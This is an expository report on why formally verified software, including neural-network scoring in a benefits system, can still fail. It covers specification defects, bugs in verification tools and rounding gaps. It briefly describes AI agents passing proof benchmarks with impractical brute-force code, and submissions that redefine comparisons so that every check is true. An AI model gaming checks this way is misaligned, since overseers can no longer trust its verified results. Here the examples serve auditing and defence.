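*The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) gives an example from social benefits. A programmer may assume that each child belongs to one household until a lawyer asks about parents who share custody. Some ambiguities are drafting mistakes, but legislators also leave terms open on purpose. In court, each side can argue for its own reading until a judge decides. Software applies one reading to everyone from the first day, usually before any court has ruled, and the people it decides about cannot argue for a different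 one within the program.

*Rules, Computation and Politics* examined such decisions in French housing benefits. The researchers had no access to the official source code, so they rebuilt the calculation and met the officials who write the housing rules. They named three kinds of choice that developers make unnoticed when they translate the law into code: imprecision, simplification and invisibilisation. They treated errors in published legal texts as a normal part of administrative work. Code that translated such a text perfectly would reproduce its errors, and a proof would confirm that the code matched the flawed text.

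### Defects in carefully written specifications

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) counts the mistakes that survive expert review. It presents a benchmark in which AI agents write software and prove it correct, with 43 projects and 2,705 specifications in the formal language Lean. The researchers reviewed every specification by hand, then let AI agents challenge the specifications with machine-checked proofs. An agent could prove that the reference program violates a specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that several specifications contradict one another. A person compared each challenge with the original source.

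This process confirmed 38 defects in 9 of the 43 released projects, and the team repaired them all before the final evaluation. Mistranslated definitions accounted for 18, missing conditions for 17, mismatches with the reference program for two, and a direct conflict for one. The defects amount to about 1.4 per cent of the specifications. Some share a root cause and 16 were in a single project, so they are not 38 independent mistakes.

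The direct conflict concerned Base64, a way of writing data as plain text that uses the equals sign as padding. One specification required the program to recognise this padding. Another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character table, including the equals sign, so no program could satisfy both. Manual review missed the conflict, and an agent then exposed it with a very short proof.

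All these defects made a specification false or impossible to satisfy, so an honest attempt at a proof would eventually have failed. A specification that is too weak is a greater risk for an auditor, because it makes the proof easier and gives the challenger nothing to refute. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot ensure that a specification is complete or has the correct meaning.

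One of their own projects assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses an efficient but intricate algorithm. Three of the four agent configurations instead wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved all 19 specifications. No specification covered running time, so the proofs succeeded even though the program would be useless in practice. With 20 workers, it would have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments.

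The definitions behind a property can also make it trivial. Vero's grader screens for submissions that redefine "less than or equal to" for decimal numbers so that every comparison is true. In a specification that uses it, the comparison would read the same but rule nothing out. In the benefits system, the definition of *reviewed* could cause the same problem, so an auditor needs to read that definition as well as the formula.

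### What writing a property reveals, and how to test it

Defenders of formal methods can reply that writing a property is useful even when the result is imperfect, because it forces people to make choices that an ordinary sentence leaves unstated. Before the vendor can formalise "no household loses payment without human review", someone has to decide whether a reduction counts as a loss and whether opening a file for four seconds counts as a review. On security, Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that a specification forces developers to state which parts of a system trust which others, and does so earlier than anything else in the schedule. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues that a formal language for French tax law gives people new ways to understand and debate it.

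The French family benefits error supports this reply. The advantage does not depend on completing a proof, but it does depend on who can see the choices. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes design decisions in agencies' mandatory software as a form of invisible policymaking, and those decisions would remain just as invisible in a formula that only the vendor's engineers can read. Sistany also concedes that if the developers put a trust boundary in the wrong place, the proof will verify the system against that misplaced boundary.

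The agency can test a property by applying it to designs that it already knows to be unacceptable.

| Unacceptable design | Verdict of P |
|---|---|
| The computer suspends payment after 30 days without review | Rejected |
| A nightly job writes a review record and then suspends payment | Accepted, if *reviewed* means that a record exists |
| A flagged file waits forever | Accepted |
| The computer cuts the payment to one cent without review | Accepted |

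A better specification uses a label, *decided*, that becomes true only when a named officer enters a decision, and combines two formulas:

¬(suspended ∨ reduced) W decided

G(flagged → F decided)

Each of the four designs violates at least one of the formulas, and the original six-state model still satisfies them all if Reviewed carries the new label. A design in which the officer decides to continue the payment but the computer suspends it anyway would also satisfy them. The vendor's sentence permits that too, because a review took place, so the agency would have to ask for a stronger claim. The list of bad designs should come from caseworkers or claimants' advisers, because the author of a formula is likely to overlook the same cases when listing bad designs.

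Independent review helps, but reading a formula is harder than it looks. Merigoux and colleagues deliberately reversed a comparison in Catala code for section 121, then showed the code to 18 law students who had never programmed. After a question session, seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of those seven had spotted the reversed sign. The researchers found this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction. Such a review would be a poor safeguard, although the students were French and unfamiliar with US tax law. In Vero, one AI auditor found 33 of the 38 defects, and a second found 30, including the five that the first had missed.

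A reviewer can write a formula from the plain-language safety claim before seeing the vendor's, so that the vendor's version doesn't influence theirs. A tool can then check whether the two formulas are equivalent and, if they aren't, produce an example run that satisfies one but not the other. The agency can discuss that run without reading any logic.

The usual way to check a program that implements statutory rules is to run test cases whose answers a lawyer has worked out by hand. Merigoux points out that the French income tax program has thousands of input variables, so lawyers cannot cover every combination that triggers a provision. *CUTECat* (2024) automates the generation of test inputs for Catala programs, which can still contain bugs despite the collaboration with lawyers. Merigoux also suggests checking a formula against the stated purpose of the law. For example, under one article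 of the Social Security Code, family benefits depend on household income and the number of children. Another article sets out the calculation, and a proof can confirm that this calculation depends on both.

Corrections to a specification also need testing. In one Vero project, four specifications compared counts that could grow too large for 64-bit numbers. The first proposed repair was also wrong, and the second AI auditor rejected it. After the final repair, the team proved that the corrected specifications hold for the reference program, which is stronger evidence than not finding a new counterexample.

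Sistany warns that when a proof fails, an organisation can either fix the software or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. Under pressure to release, weakening the specification can look like engineering judgement. The vendor in the benefits example did something similar when it kept the 30-day rule and assumed that officers would always review files in time. Sistany recommends that organisations review changes to a specification as strictly as changes to code. An auditor who sees only the final formula cannot tell whether it was the vendor's first attempt or one adopted after proofs of earlier versions failed.

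## Errors in verification tools and in the software a proof trusts

A bug in the verification tools can produce a wrong verdict even when the property is carefully written. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found an extreme case in IronFleet, a verified library for running the same program on several servers. A build tool ran the verifier on each file and read its output to see whether the file had passed. If the prover (the program that searches for a proof) crashed, the build tool stopped reading before the line that reported the crash and recorded a success. It would then accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because IronFleet's developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

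### What the trusted base contains

The build tool was part of IronFleet's trusted base: the tools, libraries, runtime and hardware that must work correctly for a proof to apply and that nobody has verified. (A runtime is the support code that a compiled program needs while it runs, for example to allocate memory.) In the benefits system, the trusted base might look like this:

| Component | Task | Possible effect of a fault |
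|---|---|---|
| Parser | Reads the model and the formula | The tool checks a different formula |
| Solver or search procedure | Looks for a violating run | It misses the run through Overdue |
| Proof checker | Confirms each step of a proof | It accepts a false theorem |
| Build scripts | Run the tools and report the results | A crash looks like a success |
| Compiler | Turns source code into machine code | The installed program differs from the verified source |
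| Runtime and libraries | Allocate memory and read files | The program crashes or overwrites data |
| Operating system and hardware | Run the program and store its data | The payment database loses an officer's decision |

A fault in the parser, solver, checker or scripts can make the verdict wrong, so the premise that the tools work correctly fails. If the fault is in the compiler, runtime or machine, the verdict on the model may be right while the installed system behaves differently from the model.

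Many verification tools rely on the same few solvers, so a bug in one solver can affect many tools. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced check in cvc5, a popular solver for verifying a type of cryptographic program. The bug could have invalidated proofs about such programs. TBTL found and fixed it while testing its own verifier.

### Certificates and small checkers

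A verifier can reduce the trusted base by producing a certificate, which is evidence that a much simpler program can check. A counterexample is a certificate that a property fails, since anyone can replay it on the model. To certify that P holds of the six-state model, the model checker can output a set of states I that meets three conditions:

1. Received is in I.
2. No state in I has the label *suspended*.
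3. Every arrow from a state in I leads to a state in I or to a state with the label *reviewed*.

The set I = {Received, Scored, Flagged, Paid} meets all three conditions, which a reader can confirm by checking five arrows. A run starts in I and can leave it only through a review, so no suspension can come before a review. In the seven-state model, no such set exists, because condition 3 would require I to include Scored, Flagged, Overdue and finally Suspended, which condition 2 forbids. A faulty search that missed the violation could still print "proved", but it could not produce a valid certificate. The auditor would need to trust only the short program that checks the three conditions and the code that reads the model.

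The same approach works for the scoring function whose range the verifier split in half. The certificate would list the pieces, and a checker would confirm that they cover the whole range and recompute the bounds for each piece.

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, separates searching for proofs from checking them. Its automated search procedures can be large and complicated, but a core program called the kernel checks the proofs they produce. A bug in a search procedure should therefore lead to a failed proof rather than a false theorem.

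The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out a series of increasingly strict checks. The weakest is the pair of blue check marks the editor shows beside a theorem. These appear even if an earlier result the theorem relies on has a gap in its proof. A user can find such gaps by printing the theorem's axioms, the statements it takes for granted. An ordinary proof depends on at most three standard axioms, and a gap shows up as an extra one. Lean cannot check that added axioms are consistent, so according to its documentation, a proof that relies on an axiom is only as trustworthy as that axiom.

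For the strictest check, the auditor writes the theorem statement independently. A tool called comparator then builds the vendor's proof in isolation, confirms that it proves the auditor's statement, and rechecks it with the kernel. Comparator can also run nanoda, a checker written by a different developer in another programming language. The Reference recommends this procedure for high-risk cases in which a proof may be malicious, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. The auditor must still trust Lean's logic, comparator itself, the isolation and the statement, and must assume that no bug affects all the checkers at once.

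### Two kernel bugs in one week

A small checker can also be wrong. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) reports a bug in Lean's kernel that Patrick Hulin found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program get any statement accepted as a theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was not affected.

Six days later, the developers fixed a more serious bug. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), an attacker could exploit it even when the user followed the recommended procedure with comparator. Ramana Kumar had used AI to help produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a conjecture about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. The Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, adds that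 the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the old version had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both.

The developers conclude that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both checkers. The checkers also have to be independent of each other. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had ported the relevant code from the kernel. An auditor also should not multiply the checkers' error rates to estimate the chance that both fail, because someone trying to deceive them can look for a false proof that both accept.

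These bugs cast little doubt on proofs written in good faith. The Collatz proof bypassed the part of Lean that normally catches the error, which an ordinary user would have no reason to do. If a vendor's proof predates the fixes, the auditor can ask for it to be rechecked with current versions.

### A contradiction that the axiom list revealed

Lean can also accept a false statement when the kernel works correctly. To save time, a proof may use native evaluation, in which Lean runs a calculation as compiled code and the kernel accepts the result without repeating the calculation. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows how this can go wrong. Its example is a basic text function that has both a logical definition, which proofs refer to, and compiled code, which runs. For one extreme input, the logical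 definition gave an empty text and the compiled code did not.

Trail of Bits used ordinary evaluation to prove that the result was empty, and native evaluation to prove that it was not. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines gave a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the editor showed its usual blue check marks beside it. Anthropic's genuine formal proof of the theorem takes 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem is true, but the same contradiction would also have proved its negation.

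The printed list of axioms revealed the trick, because it contained the three standard axioms and a fourth that recorded the use of native evaluation. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each calculation of this kind, so a reader can see which results the proof assumes. Each such axiom adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, and external checkers cannot repeat the calculation because they do not have that compiler. The axiom does not mean that the proof is wrong, and The Lean Language Reference describes some standard uses of native evaluation as generally trustworthy.

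The Lean developers fixed the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and the mismatch itself within five days. A mismatch like this can also affect a program whose proof uses only the standard axioms. The theorem is then true of the logical definition, but the agency would run the compiled code.

### Testing a verified compression program

A test of lean-zip in April 2026 found faults in both the runtime and the unverified code around a proof. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct without human help. One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level:

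decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Taken alone, the theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. It does not cover damaged or hostile files.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of code verified in Lean. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and asked Claude to look for faults. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 executions, and found no memory errors in the verified application code.

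This is good evidence that memory errors in that code are rare or absent. It is much weaker evidence for the theorem, because these tools look for crashes and memory errors and would not detect a file that decompressed to the wrong contents. The proofs may also not be the only reason for the result. Claude attributed it to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors even in programs without proofs.

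Claude found a memory overflow in the Lean runtime function that allocates arrays. Every version of Lean 4 at the time had this fault, and it was not specific to lean-zip, since other Lean programs use the same function. The overflow doesn't refute lean-zip's theorem, which concerns the logical definitions, but it shows that a program can satisfy its theorem and still overwrite memory when it runs.

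The other fault was a crash in the archive parser, the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP files. The parser took the size of a compressed item from the file and requested that much memory without checking whether the file was that large. The developers had proved nothing about this parser, so the crash is no evidence against the proofs, but it does show that calling all of lean-zip "verified" was misleading. Even the blog post, whose opening summary correctly describes the parser as never verified, counts ZIP handling as verified code when describing the test setup.

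A file could trigger either fault through the size that the parser failed to check. If the benefits agency let households upload documents as ZIP files, the unverified parser would process a malicious file before any of the verified code did.

### How often neural-network verifiers are wrong

For neural networks, an annual competition compares verifiers on the same problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing if it remains undecided, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If a tool has probability q of being wrong, answering is worth on average

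10(1 − q) − 150q = 10 − 160q

points. This is positive only if q is below 1/16, so a guess pays only when the tool is more than 93.75 per cent likely to be right.

The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a violation, they accept the violation only if the second tool supplies a valid counterexample. A reported proof therefore counts as correct unless somebody refutes it, so the error count excludes any false proof that nobody caught.

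The main track had 3,373 instances. The table shows the four highest-ranked tools and Agate, which came last.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Penalised | Undecided or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | 2,164 |

The organisers penalised 1,135 answers, 955 of them from Agate. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, so many of its verdicts may still have been right. The other 180 penalties went to seven tools. Five tools had none, including Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding agent. The published totals combine wrong verdicts with missing counterexamples, so they do not show how many penalties were for false proofs.

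Some of the accepted proofs are also doubtful. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling inputs and running an optimiser, which under-approximates the true range. Its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still credited it with nine proofs on a set of 21 image-generation instances, one more than either of the two leading tools. They also credited ACT, which ranked tenth overall, with proving all 200 instances in an image-recognition set, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be better at that type of network, or some of its proofs may be false. No tool found a counterexample, so the scores do not show which explanation is right.

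Two sets of instances address this problem directly. One encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers as neural networks. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, received 14 penalties. The other set, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this set, and α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the set, received its only penalty there.

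The share of undecided instances depends heavily on the networks. For ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, three tools decided all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance, though some had originally taken days. On another set of 60 instances, chosen to include many hard ones, the best tool decided only 38. An undecided instance is not evidence of either safety or danger, so a vendor that reports only its successful proofs leaves out information that the agency needs.

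### Why the competition changed its rule on rounding

Computers round numbers, so a verifier and the program that runs the neural network can get slightly different outputs for the same input. Earlier verification competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that satisfied the conditions only within a small tolerance. Under that rule, two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

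Suppose the benefits system flags claims at 0.70, and the highest possible score in some group of claims is 0.69995. A verifier can correctly prove that the system never flags a claim in this group. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit the claim that scores 0.69995 as a counterexample, and the organisers would have to accept that too.

Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy the stated conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on this input in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any proof. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points. However, the organisers do not penalise tools that reported a proof, so the proof in the example would stand.

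Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise, because the reference software also rounds and a borderline case could give a different result elsewhere. An auditor should check how close the proved bound is to the threshold. A proof that scores stay below 0.65 would still hold despite small rounding differences, but one with a bound of 0.69995 might not hold for the installed software.

### Whether faults outside the verified part count against verification

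Defenders of verification can point out that most of these faults were outside the verified code. A systematic study by Fonseca and colleagues supports this. They spent more than eight months examining IronFleet and two other verified research systems, Verdi and Chapar, all of which coordinate data across several servers. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and disk, two in the specifications and three in the verification tools. For example, Verdi's connecting code assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and the server crashed if it did not.

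The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules servers follow to agree on shared data. Of 555 sampled bugs that users and developers reported over a year in four unverified systems, 12 were in the protocols. The lean-zip blog post cites a similar result for CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which testers found bugs in an unverified part but none in the verified optimisation steps.

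Fonseca and colleagues attribute the pattern to redundancy. One mistake is enough to make unverified code fail, but a verified component violates its proved property only if its code contains a mistake and a matching fault in the specification or verifier hides it.

This is a good argument, but the bug counts do not measure how much verification helps. Fonseca and colleagues say they do not intend a direct comparison, because the unverified systems were larger, had more features and had many more users. In the mailing-list discussion *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with other techniques given the same resources, which the study does not make. Developers also tend to verify the parts they can describe precisely, and code that deals with networks, disks and files from unknown sources may be more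 prone to faults anyway.

Even so, the absence of known faults in the verified parts of lean-zip, CompCert and the three server systems counts in favour of verification. If faults cluster outside the verified parts, the agency needs to know which components are unverified, so this is the most important thing for a vendor to disclose.

Knowing the boundary also reduces the work of testing. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools in which Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs typically came to only a few hundred lines. They built tests that focused on these parts instead of the verified code, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

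Some of their tests checked the verification tools by giving them tasks that should fail. The agency can do the same with the seven-state model, which violates P. If the vendor's tools report that P holds for this model, the tools have a fault. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that aviation developers generally have to show that a tool is dependable before they can use its results as certification evidence. The seven-state test is a much weaker check, but it takes minutes, and a similar one would have exposed the fault in IronFleet's build tool.

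## Differences between the verified model and the running system

The running-system premise is that the installed system behaves as the design does. An implementation gap is any difference in behaviour between the verified formal model and the running system. Such a gap means the installed system can do something that a correct theorem rules out. In a neural network, one source of the gap is arithmetic, because most verifiers use exact real numbers while computers calculate with rounded ones.

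### Sums that depend on their order

Most software for neural networks stores numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Double precision (64 bits) keeps 53 significant digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ but only the even ones just above that, so the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. The result of a sum then depends on its order:

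(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Over the real numbers, both results are 1. In single precision (32 bits), the same thing happens at 2²⁴ (16,777,216), which is the number of cents in 167,772.16 euros.

Suppose the benefits system's scoring function contains this sum, z, and the score is 0.71 − 0.02z. Over the real numbers, z is 1 and the score is 0.69, so a verifier correctly proves that the system does not flag the claim. If the installed software adds the terms in the first order, z is 0, the score is 0.71, and the system flags the claim.

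Real networks seldom add numbers of such different sizes, but they add thousands at each step. Graphics processors (GPUs) split these sums among many parallel units. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the split can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. A claim's score can therefore change slightly with the number of other claims in the batch. The paper cites accuracy differences of up to nine percentage points across batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and GPU generations for one language model with 7 billion parameters, running in a 16-bit format.

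Rounding can also make a property false when the order never changes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to intermediate results:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as its input grows. In single precision, its value at 15 is 0.9375, but at the slightly larger input 15.00000286 it is about 0.93749994. A vendor could prove over the real numbers that a larger debt never lowers a household's score, and the installed network could still lower the score by a tiny amount.

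### Theoretical and practical soundness

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, first showed that robustness proofs that assume real-number arithmetic can be false for the network as it runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, in *No Soundness in the Real World*, then distinguished two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that the network would give for an input x in real-number arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the installed network can produce for x in its environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software libraries and the order of operations. If that order varies between runs, one input can have several outputs, and a proof has to cover them all.

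The paper's main proposition concerns interval arithmetic, which many verifiers use to bound sums. If the environment may add the terms in any order, there is always some input and some order for which the verifier's interval misses an output that a different order produces. In the sum above, a verifier that calculates (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 has nothing to round, so it reports [1, 1], but a network that calculates (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ outputs 0. A verifier that uses the network's order rounds the first step outwards to [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and reports [0, 2], which contains both answers.

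The verifier would therefore need to find an order of addition whose interval covers all the others. Adding the terms from largest to smallest does not always work, and the three researchers suspect that no efficient method can find the extreme results in general. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would still describe the real-valued network instead of the installed one. However, if the installed network always uses one known order, a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding rules is practically sound.

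The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, using networks they had built to expose this weakness. No verifier was practically sound. All of them missed a change in behaviour caused by a different numerical precision and another caused by a different order of addition. Some verifiers handled an easier test of addition order correctly, which the researchers attribute to luck, since nothing in the method guaranteed it. A "proved" verdict from these tools therefore does not rule out a different result after installation, though the experiment does not show how often proofs fail for ordinary networks.

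### From the trained model to the verifier

The verifier may also receive a different network from the one that runs. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual chain. A developer trains a model in a framework such as PyTorch, an exporter converts it to a file in the exchange format ONNX, and the verifier reads that file. The installed service may run the original model or another conversion of it.

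```
PyTorch model ---> exporter ---> ONNX file ---> verifier
      |
      +----------> server software ---> scores in use
```

The meaning of the model can change at several points along the way.

| Where | How the benefits system could differ from the verified file |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The service divides monthly income by 4,000 before scoring, but the proof assumes division by 5,000 |
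| Padding | A claim has three payslips and room for twelve; the service fills the gaps with the last payslip, and the verified file uses zeros |
| Operator versions | Two versions of ONNX define the same operation slightly differently |
| Precision | The verifier uses real numbers and the service uses a 16-bit format |
| Batch handling | The service treats the wrong dimension of a table as the list of claims and mixes values from different households |
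| Branches | The exporter records only the steps of one sample run, so a special rule for missing income is absent from the file |

A proof about a file with the wrong padding is still valid, but it applies to a calculation the agency never performs. *TORCHLEAN* notes that such mistakes are ordinary bugs in machine learning and that the software often keeps running normally.

ONNX has no formal semantics, that is, no mathematical definition of what each file computes, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). A working group formed in 2024 to write one for a safety-related subset of ONNX, but as of 2026 it had announced no release date. Roy and colleagues also point out that developers sometimes merge several networks into one file because the older query language allowed only one, so the verified file is not one of the files that run. Their new version of the language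 allows several networks and makes users state the type of number they expect. They stress that a verification result should record the ONNX version, which people sometimes omit.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) adds that an ONNX file does not specify the order of operations, and that most publications on verification assume that a result about the file also holds for the original network. An auditor can test this assumption by sending the same claims through the verified file and the installed service and comparing the scores. The comparison would probably expose a wrong divisor or wrong padding at once, but it could miss a branch that few claims reach.

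TorchLean, a framework by George and colleagues, avoids the export step by defining the network once in Lean and using that definition both to run it and to verify it. Its explicit model of 32-bit arithmetic is slow. In one experiment, a step in refining a small control network took about 1,212 seconds with this model, compared with about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. TorchLean can also call fast GPU routines, but it does not prove them correct. Their agreement with the formal definition is a stated assumption, which an auditor can read and test.

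### The program around the network

In an automated decision system, other software prepares the network's input and turns its output into a decision. The 2025 paper on programming languages divides a program of this kind into four parts: an encoder e that turns a record into numbers, the network f, a decoder u that turns the network's output into an answer, and the remaining program s. A proof about f supports a claim about the whole program only if two further results hold. The property proved of f must guarantee that e, f and u together produce correct answers, and correct answers must guarantee that s behaves correctly.

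Suppose a verifier has proved that, in the benefits system, no claim with a monthly income below 800 euros and an unchanged address scores more than 0.65. The vendor concludes that the system never flags these households, but three unverified parts of the system could make that conclusion false.

The first difference is in the data join that combines the claim form with tax records. If it matches people by name and date of birth, it may attach another person's income of 3,100 euros to the claim. The network then scores a household that does not exist, and the theorem does not apply because the recorded income is above 800 euros.

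The flagging threshold may be stored in a settings file outside the network. If a manager lowers it from 0.70 to 0.60 to find more overpayments, the system can flag a claim that scores 0.62, although the proved bound of 0.65 is still correct. A separate rule can also override the threshold, for example by flagging every claim from a list of addresses whatever its score.

A different assertion, that no household loses payment without human review, depends on the reviewer's screen, which is also unverified. If the screen preselects "suspend" and hides documents that arrived after the claim was flagged, an officer can enter that decision with one click, without seeing the documents. The label *decided* then becomes true and the run satisfies the earlier specification, even though few people would consider this a human review.

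Developers could verify some of these parts. The comparison with the threshold is a single line of code, and a formal model could include the override rule. The join is harder to verify because its correctness depends on whether the records identify the right people, and the screen's effect depends on how officers use it. To check both, an auditor would need to follow a sample of real claims from the original documents to the final decision.

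Encoding also creates false alarms. A yes-or-no answer on the form becomes 1 or 0, but verifiers often allow every value in between because checking each combination of answers separately takes much longer. A verifier can then report a counterexample in which an answer equals 0.97, which no household could submit.

### Fixing the order or using fixed-point numbers

Developers can make results repeatable by fixing the order of operations. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this gives identical results only while the model, software and device stay the same, so an unannounced model update would end the guarantee. Even with a fixed order, a proof applies to the running system only if the verifier uses the same order.

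Most published measurements of how much repeatable execution slows a system come from large language models, and they vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early set of routines with a fixed order of operations reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent, and that later engineering cut the overhead to about 34 per cent. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed every request in its batch, and throughput fell by 56 per cent. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8 per cent extra latency for its own system. Yang and colleagues enforced a fixed order in a compiler, and 19 of 27 GPU routines ran within 10 per cent of their usual speed.

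The fastest way to split a sum depends on the batch size. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a fixed split creates extra work because it has to serve every batch size. A small scoring network is much easier to control, since it can run on a single processor core that always adds the terms in the same order.

In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of addition does not affect the result as long as no sum goes out of range. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines a fixed-point number as n/2ᶠ, where n is a whole number with a limited number of bits and f is fixed. With 16 bits and f = 8, the available numbers run from −128 to just under 128 in steps of 1/256. Adding these numbers amounts to adding their values of n, and whole numbers give the same total in any order.

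Converting a trained network to fixed-point arithmetic (quantisation) changes its outputs, and a verifier has to bound the change. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, calculate bounds that account for both rounding and the clamping of out-of-range values. If the original network's score never exceeds 0.65 in exact arithmetic and the quantisation error is at most 0.02, the converted network's score stays below 0.70. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, their more precise method gave error bounds about 70 to 85 per cent narrower than an earlier tool's for the two smallest input regions tested.

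### Certification that allows for rounding

A vendor can also keep floating point and include rounding in the proof. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for robustness. The method starts from the margin m by which the highest-scoring class leads another class. A number L, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how fast this margin can change as the input changes. Over the real numbers, no change of size ε or less can alter the class if, for every other class,

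m > Lε

In floating point, rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however small the change in the input, so no constant L covers it. Murray therefore calculates a separate bound E on the effect of rounding anywhere within distance ε of the input, and requires

m > Lε + E

For example, if m is 0.05, L is 2 and ε is 0.02, the first test succeeds because Lε is 0.04. If E is 0.015, the second test fails and the tool issues no certificate.

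The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for six networks that run in single precision. For the last column, the tool also used measurements from a double-precision run of the same network to tighten E.

| Test data | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
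| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS (physics data) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss is small for most of the networks, but for CIFAR-10 it is 27.2 percentage points. In double precision, allowing for rounding caused no loss, while in 16-bit floating point the method certified no inputs. Murray's timings of a few milliseconds per check show that the known remedies are no longer too inefficient for networks like these, although *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026), which concerns embedded devices, calls them far too inefficient for practical use.

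Murray's theory assumes that the computer rounds after every operation according to the usual standard. It does not yet cover GPU routines that merge several operations into one. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the Python program that issues the certificates is unverified, so the certificates rely on that program being correct.

### Verifying the code itself

Software verifiers analyse the program that implements a network, including its rounding. The 2025 benchmark that contains the SoftSign example has 912 tasks written in C, each with a known answer, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Researchers ran eight verifiers on the benchmark, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of tasks, a wrong one on 3 per cent, and none on the rest.

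The average tool correctly solved 42 per cent of the tasks for individual layers and 3 per cent of those for a set of networks trained to control simulated vehicles and similar systems. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones, while ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones.

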